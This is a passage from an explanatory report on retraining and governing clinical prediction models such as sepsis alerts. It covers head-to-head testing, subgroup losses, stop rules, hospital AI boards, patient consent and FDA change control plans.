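The paper reports that these updates raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with an unchanged model. That figure is hard to believe and may be a misprint, because a gain that large is possible only if the unchanged model had fallen to 0.56 or below. An improvement is plausible, but hospitals should not rely on its reported size.

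Retraining automatically after every shift would also be risky, because the software could retrain on faulty values caused by a unit error. A shift should prompt an investigation before any retraining.

#### What changed in Epic's sepsis model

Epic redesigned its model for version 2 rather than retraining version 1. Version 2 ranked patients better than version 1 at all four health systems in the 2026 validation. Wong and colleagues explain that version 1 was a logistic regression that used antibiotics as a predictor. Version 2 combines many decision trees, addresses earlier criticisms of the method, and lets each hospital tune it to local records. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations were using version 2, and more than 100 still had version 1.

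Both versions scored the same patients, which makes the comparison fair in one important way, but two other things make it less fair. First, all four sites tuned version 2 before using it, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new design rather than the local data. Second, only version 2's alerts were visible, and an alert may prompt a doctor to take cultures and give antibiotics. The study's definition of sepsis requires both, so version 2 could have made some of its own predictions look correct. The simulation by Vaid and colleagues has the opposite bias, because successful alerts there look like false ones.

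Wong and colleagues think the bias was small, because sepsis rates stayed the same after the change and the hospitals already used sepsis alerts. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because version 2's scores are unreliable then. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. Version 1 had no such restriction, so the study can't show whether hospitals lost some early warnings by switching.

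### Tests before re-release

The team should test the retrained model and the old one on the same recent patients, none of whom were in the retrained model's training data. The team should also set the thresholds so that both models give the same number of alerts. Otherwise, the model that gives more alerts will seem more sensitive.

| | New model catches | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model catches** | 366 | 24 |
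| **Old model misses** | 50 | 80 |

Sensitivity rises from 75% to 80%. Because both models scored the same patients, the margin of error on the 5-point gain is only about 3 points. Clinicians should read the charts of the 24 patients whom only the old model caught, since the update would newly put them at risk.

If the old model's alerts were live, the comparison is biased against it, because patients it helped to save count as its false alarms. Records from before the alert was introduced, or from wards that never had it, can show how large this bias is. The final threshold must also be set on patients who were not used for retraining. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, doing this fixed a retraining process that had been failing on one of the test streams.

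**Subgroups.** An update can help patients on average but leave some worse off. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) added laboratory results to a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission, and compared this version with one retrained on the old inputs. Each model flagged the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

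| Admitted patients without laboratory results | Caught after plain retraining | Caught after adding laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Hospital 2 | 22.6% | 4.9% |

The updated model caught more patients overall and its calibration looked better, so a team that checked only those results would have approved it. But patients with no blood tests ranked lower, because tested patients' scores rose above theirs. Giving the two groups separate thresholds reversed most or all of the loss with almost no downside. A hospital should therefore check results by missing data as well as by age, sex and ethnicity. An update can also close a gap in one population but not another. A kidney-injury model built on US veterans' records did worse for women. University of Michigan IHPI's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* reports that updating the model with data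 from an academic hospital largely closed that gap for non-veterans but not for veterans.

Results on stored data are usually better than live ones, as with Michigan's infection model. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results, where AUROC was generally several percentage points lower than on stored records. It recommends basing the final decision on the silent trial. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* adds that the trial should measure calibration, net benefit and the number of alerts, and report results by subgroup.

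The team needs to test the exact model that will go live. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a Scottish model whose developers could not take the trained version out of a secure research environment for privacy reasons, so they retrained it elsewhere and compared the new version's AUROC and calibration with the original's.

Published guidance has little detail on how to practice a rollback, so this drill is only a suggestion. On a quiet weekday, while the new model is still running silently, an engineer puts a wrong lactate unit into a copy of the live feed. The team then checks that the trigger fires, that the fallback starts with its own threshold and handles the bad values safely, and that the message reaches the wards. They also record how long each step takes. If the fallback fails, the release should wait.

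Before the release, the team should write a stop rule that lists which results will end it. Sensitivity takes weeks to measure, so the rule should also include a faster measure, such as the number of alerts. In the look-back example, a working alert flagged 250 patients in three weeks, or about 12 a day. If alerts occur independently, a limit of three standard deviations from that average would stop the model on any day with more than 22 alerts or fewer than two. Chance alone would trigger a stop about once a year.

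That rule would catch both versions of the unit error within a day, since one version would flag nearly all of the hospital's roughly 86 new patients and the other almost nobody. It would not catch an update that stopped flagging a small group of patients, so the rule should also cover a weekly count of alerts for patients without laboratory results.

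## Who should decide whether to retrain, and what can an ethics or governance board add?

Before anyone chooses the limits for a stop rule, whoever maintains the model has to decide whether to retrain it. If the hospital bought the model, the manufacturer decides. The hospital's AI governance board then decides whether to use the new version on its patients. An ethics committee can advise on both decisions but usually can't make either.

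### Four bodies with different powers

| Body | What it reviews | Typical members | Power over a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical ethics committee | Moral disagreements about care, usually one patient at a time | Doctors, nurses, an ethicist, a social worker or chaplain | Advises |
| Research ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board) | Studies that involve people or their data | Scientists, non-scientists and someone from outside the institution | Can approve, change or stop a study, but does not control ordinary care |
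| AI governance board | AI tools that the hospital uses or wants to use | Clinicians, data scientists, and IT, legal and safety staff | Can approve, restrict or withdraw a tool locally, if hospital leaders have given it that power |
| Manufacturer's change-control group | Changes to the product | Engineers, quality and regulatory staff, a medical adviser | Decides what to build and release, within regulators' rules |

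Whether the work counts as research or ordinary care determines whose approval the hospital needs. US rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. Retraining an alert so that it keeps working for the hospital's own patients is usually quality improvement. Switching the alert on in randomly chosen wards to measure its effect would probably count as research.

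Hospitals handle the overlap between AI governance and research ethics review in different ways. At UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, the AI committee works with the research ethics board so that one or the other covers every application (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022, *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*). Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for teams seeking approval, lets the review committee require a research ethics protocol before clinical use.

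### Questions that data can't settle

What failed and whether the new model performs better on the same patients are technical questions. A board can't settle them by vote, but it should ask for the evidence and check that there is enough of it. Value questions remain even when everyone agrees on the facts.

One question is whether leaving a weakened alert on would do more harm than turning it off. Suppose a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a week, and its alert now catches 12 of them and raises 87 false alarms. Staff would have recognized nine of the 12 just as early without it. The alert therefore helps three patients a week and raises 29 false alarms for each patient it helps.

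Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what a false alarm leads to, which could be two minutes of a nurse's time or a course of unneeded antibiotics. People tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. A committee may therefore feel responsible for the antibiotics but blame bad luck when a case is missed after it switches the alert off. Recording both numbers in the meeting minutes makes the missed cases harder to dismiss.

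#### Better on average, worse for dialysis patients

Now suppose the manufacturer retrains the alert, and the hospital tests the old and new versions on stored records of 1,000 sepsis patients, about a year's worth. Of these patients, 100 were on dialysis. The first two options give the same total number of alerts.

| Option | Caught, of 100 on dialysis | Caught, of 900 others | All caught | False alarms |
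|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 75 | 675 | 750 | 4,500 |
| Use the new version for everyone | 62 | 738 | 800 | 4,450 |
| Use the new version, with a lower threshold for dialysis patients | 76 | 738 | 814 | 4,850 |
| Use the new version, but keep the old one for dialysis patients | 75 | 738 | 813 | 4,550 |

Using the new version for everyone raises overall sensitivity from 75% to 80%, but lowers it from 75% to 62% for dialysis patients. The first step is to check whether that loss is real. If the old version alone caught 19 of the dialysis patients and the new version alone caught 6, the 13-point loss has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is probably real. But a team that tests 20 groups in which nothing has changed has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference. The board should therefore name the groups it cares about before the test.

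A board that looks only at the total would choose the new version for everyone, since it catches 50 more cases than the old one, but a board that refuses to make any group worse off would reject it. Infection is already one of the main causes of death among people on dialysis, which strengthens the case for protecting them. But the board also has to consider the other patients, since keeping the old version would miss 63 more cases among them.

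The last two options avoid most of this conflict, so a board should ask for more options before weighing groups against each other. Compared with using the new version for everyone, keeping the old one for dialysis patients catches 13 more cases and adds 100 false alarms. If a quarter of those cases lead to earlier treatment, as in the previous example, that is about 31 false alarms for each patient helped. For the lower threshold, the figure is about 114. A board that left the weakened alert on at 29 false alarms per patient helped would struggle to explain why 31 is too many for dialysis patients. Keeping a record of past decisions makes such comparisons possible.

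Running two versions also means monitoring both and keeping a fallback for each, and the vendor may refuse. If the board has only the first two options, neither is clearly right. The board could approve the new version for three months, have nurses screen dialysis patients by hand, and require the vendor to correct the loss. Before choosing, it should ask the ethics committee and some dialysis patients for their views.

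Software thresholds involve the same judgments, but less visibly. Afdideh and colleagues contrast Duke's committee review with AEGIS, their software that judges retrained models by fixed thresholds. In its sepsis test, a shift towards patients from a second hospital led to conditional approval, while a drop in performance relative to the first approved model led to clinical review. Somebody chose to treat the first problem as less serious than the second, and a governance board might disagree.

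Setting the alert threshold is also a value judgment, even if an engineer does it, because the threshold determines the tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms. In its *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024), Duke Health asks teams to justify the thresholds they choose locally.

#### Reusing patients' data

Retraining reuses patient records collected for treatment. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement by five radiology societies, describes three models of consent: informed, opt-out and presumed. Choosing among them means balancing the benefit to society against patients' freedom to decide. The societies also want the profession to block for-profit uses of radiology data that don't help patients or serve the common good.

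By that standard, a hospital that retrains its own alert for its own patients has a strong case for presumed consent. The case is weaker if a vendor takes the records to improve a product it sells elsewhere. Stricter consent may also make the retrained model work less well for groups that often opt out, because they will have fewer records in the training data.

In their 2025 guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) deal with vendors mainly through contracts. They suggest agreements that list the permitted uses of exported data, limit exports to the minimum necessary, prohibit re-identification and give the hospital a right to audit. They also advise telling patients how AI may use their data "when appropriate" and obtaining consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance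 on Responsible Use of AI*, object that those words leave the hard questions open. Each board will have to decide what counts as relevant.

### How two boards work, and what the 2025 guidance asks for

UW Health started with a separate workgroup for each AI tool. The workgroups knew their tools well, but nobody had a view of all the models, so the health system added a central committee. The committee sets common principles and creates a subcommittee for each application, which keeps meeting after release to monitor the tool. The central committee's members include a law professor and staff from the diversity and equity office, and it stays in contact with the hospital's bioethicists.

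By 2022, the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one "non-deployment" across nine applications. The non-deployment was a model that performed too poorly to release. Both retired models worked but were no longer needed. One had predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor, and it became unnecessary when the hospital raised its regular staffing to handle growing patient numbers. Liao and colleagues deliberately don't count withdrawals for errors or poor performance as retirements, and they report no such withdrawals, so their figures don't show how the committee would respond to a deployed model that failed.

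Duke's oversight process, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, is larger. It began adding models in January 2021 and was managing 52 by 2022 (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022, *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*). Each model passes through checkpoints, including a silent evaluation on live data. To get approval, a team has to describe the likely effects of false positives and false negatives and state its criteria for updating or withdrawing the tool. Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) later calls for a current monitoring report and a review of a small group of patients.

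Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists 14 people, including doctors, nursing leaders and statisticians. The committee's three subcommittees cover regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. The head of Duke's research ethics board co-chairs the regulation subcommittee with a university lawyer and the director of regulatory affairs. Nobody is listed as a patient representative or clinical ethicist, though such people may advise the committee informally. A committee with this membership is better equipped to measure the loss for dialysis patients than to decide whether they should bear it.

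The Joint Commission and CHAI leave more of the design to each hospital. Their guidance calls for a formal governance structure, though an existing team can do this work. They suggest including people who represent the needs of patients and staff, and they want the hospital's directors or trustees to receive regular updates. Tools that drive clinical decisions need more frequent checks than administrative ones, and a vendor's update may need an unplanned check.

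In 2026, CHAI published more detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. The certification covers hospitals' governance, not individual AI products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*), so a certified hospital can still be running a poor sepsis model.

### Weak evidence that boards improve care

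Boards sometimes change decisions. Michigan's AI committee paused a sepsis alert in 2020, and Wisconsin's process kept one poor model out of use. But nobody appears to have compared patients' outcomes, or even the number of faulty models in use, between hospitals with and without such boards.

Most accounts of these boards come from the people who run them. Liao and colleagues treat the replacement of older models with better ones, some of them retrained, as proof that monitoring works. The replacements show that somebody evaluated a successor, but a keen development team might have done that without a committee. In Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, the university's oversight director says that tools with more risk than benefit do not go forward, but the article doesn't give the number of refusals.

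There is also little published guidance on what to do after release. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, cites Khan and colleagues' study of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI. Of these, 84% covered planning, but only 24% covered improvement after deployment, which would include retraining.

Boards could produce better evidence with little effort by recording, for each proposal, what the team asked for, what the board changed and how the model performed a year later. If a board never changes anything, the later performance would help show whether the teams are excellent or the reviews are too lenient.

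### Models that a hospital can't retrain

A hospital usually can't retrain a model it bought, because the vendor holds the code and the training data. But its board can refuse an update, change the threshold if the product allows it, restrict the model's alerts to certain wards, or switch them off. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the hospital keep its own record of which version is running and remain responsible for authorizing it locally, even when the vendor supplies the updates. To do this, the hospital needs a contract that requires notice of each update and lets it delay the update.

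UW Health's committee does not necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify it and its performance is well understood. This saves effort, but a model that nobody can modify may still stop working well. The mammography AI's recall rate tripled after an update to the imaging machines, even though the AI itself had not changed. A lighter review of such devices would be safer than no review.

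Some hospitals build their own models, which gives them more control and more legal duties. Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, propose a framework for doing this in Europe that involves hospital management, clinicians, developers, regulatory specialists and employee representatives. They note that German labor law gives employee representatives a say over systems that monitor staff behavior or performance. That could affect retraining, because breaking the feedback loop requires logging which alerts nurses acted on.

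#### Predetermined change control plans

In the US, a manufacturer usually needs new FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A retrained model can easily meet that test. A bug fix often doesn't if it only returns the device to the specification the FDA already authorized. So the investigation's finding also affects how quickly the manufacturer can act.

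A predetermined change control plan allows some retraining without a new application. Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve such plans in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and it has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. the method for making them, including the data, the retraining procedure, the tests, the results that count as a pass, and the way users will receive the update
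3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

After the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release any change that follows it. A plan for a sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining on newer records with the same inputs, if sensitivity stays above 75% overall and above 70% for dialysis patients. The new version in the example would fail because its sensitivity for dialysis patients is 62%, so the manufacturer would have to improve it or apply separately. Under such a plan, the manufacturer and the FDA, not the hospital, settle the value question about dialysis patients before anyone has a new model to defend.

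An update can pass the plan's tests and help most customers but still do badly in a hospital with unusual patients or equipment, so a local check is necessary. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, add that these plans work best for planned, limited changes. They are less suitable for systems built on large general-purpose models, whose behavior can shift in ways nobody described in advance.

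Many hospital tools never reach this stage. Palmieri and colleagues explain that the FDA focuses its enforcement on AI that works without a physician in the loop. For an alert that a doctor reviews, the hospital's board may be the only independent body that examines a retrained version.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered don't count as a substantial modification. A hospital that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can become the provider, with all the provider's duties. For AI in medical devices, these rules apply from August 2028.

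### Objections to boards

The most common complaint about boards is delay. In the example, the new version catches about one more sepsis case a week than the old one, so waiting a month for a meeting means about four more missed cases. Waiting to withdraw a dangerous model could do far more harm, so the emergency plan for pausing a tool has to work without a meeting. For less urgent decisions, a board can match its reviews to the risk. Bryan Health, a health system that Joyce and colleagues describe, first decides whether a proposed tool needs a full review. A full review involves five groups, each with its own 12 questions.

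The same idea could work for changes to a model already in use. The times below are suggestions.

| Change | Who decides | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model that may be unsafe | The model owner or the senior clinician on duty, alone | Immediately, with a board review within a week |
| Move the threshold within a range the board has approved | The clinical owner | The same day |
| Release a version retrained on the same inputs, with no group worse off | The board's chair and a statistician | Within a week |
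| Add new inputs or new kinds of patients, or accept a loss for any group | The full board | At the next meeting, or a special one |

The first row assumes that the fallback is reasonably safe, so the board should approve the fallback in advance.

Critics also doubt that most hospitals have the skills. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of institutions should each repeat the same work. They compare this with doctors' licenses, which hospitals rely on instead of testing every doctor's competence from scratch. They also cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had checked it for bias. Without a bias check, boards at many hospitals would not see the loss for dialysis patients.

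CHAI has proposed private laboratories that would test models for everyone. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant vendors. Shared testing would help small hospitals, but it can't replace all local checks. Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different health systems to catch the same share of cases, so a central laboratory could not have set one threshold for all of them. A small hospital could rely on shared tests for overall accuracy and do its own checks of the threshold, the data feeds and the results for a few important patient groups.

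A third worry is that boards approve whatever comes to them. Wisconsin's record of ten deployments and one refusal is consistent with this, but also with a process in which weak proposals drop out early. Separating the people who oversee a tool from those who deployed it helps, as it does in an investigation. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US nonprofit, recommends explicit go/no-go thresholds in *AI Governance*. Such thresholds make it harder to approve a model just because its developers have worked hard on it. A board could also test itself by reviewing the file of an old model that later failed, with the model's name and outcome removed.

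Finally, a board can make it harder to hold anyone responsible. If 14 people approve a retrained model, each can blame the others, and the vendor and the doctors can blame the board. Yang and colleagues describe accountability for clinical AI as already fragmented among developers, hospitals and clinicians. Palmieri and colleagues expect that a doctor facing a lawsuit could cite the new guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible, and that a hospital that could not afford to comply would be in a difficult position.

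Joyce and colleagues propose naming the person accountable for final safety decisions about each tool. The board can still deliberate, but that person signs the decision to retrain, release or withdraw the tool, and records any disagreement. The hospital also has to name a successor whenever that person changes jobs, or the next rollback may happen with nobody in charge.
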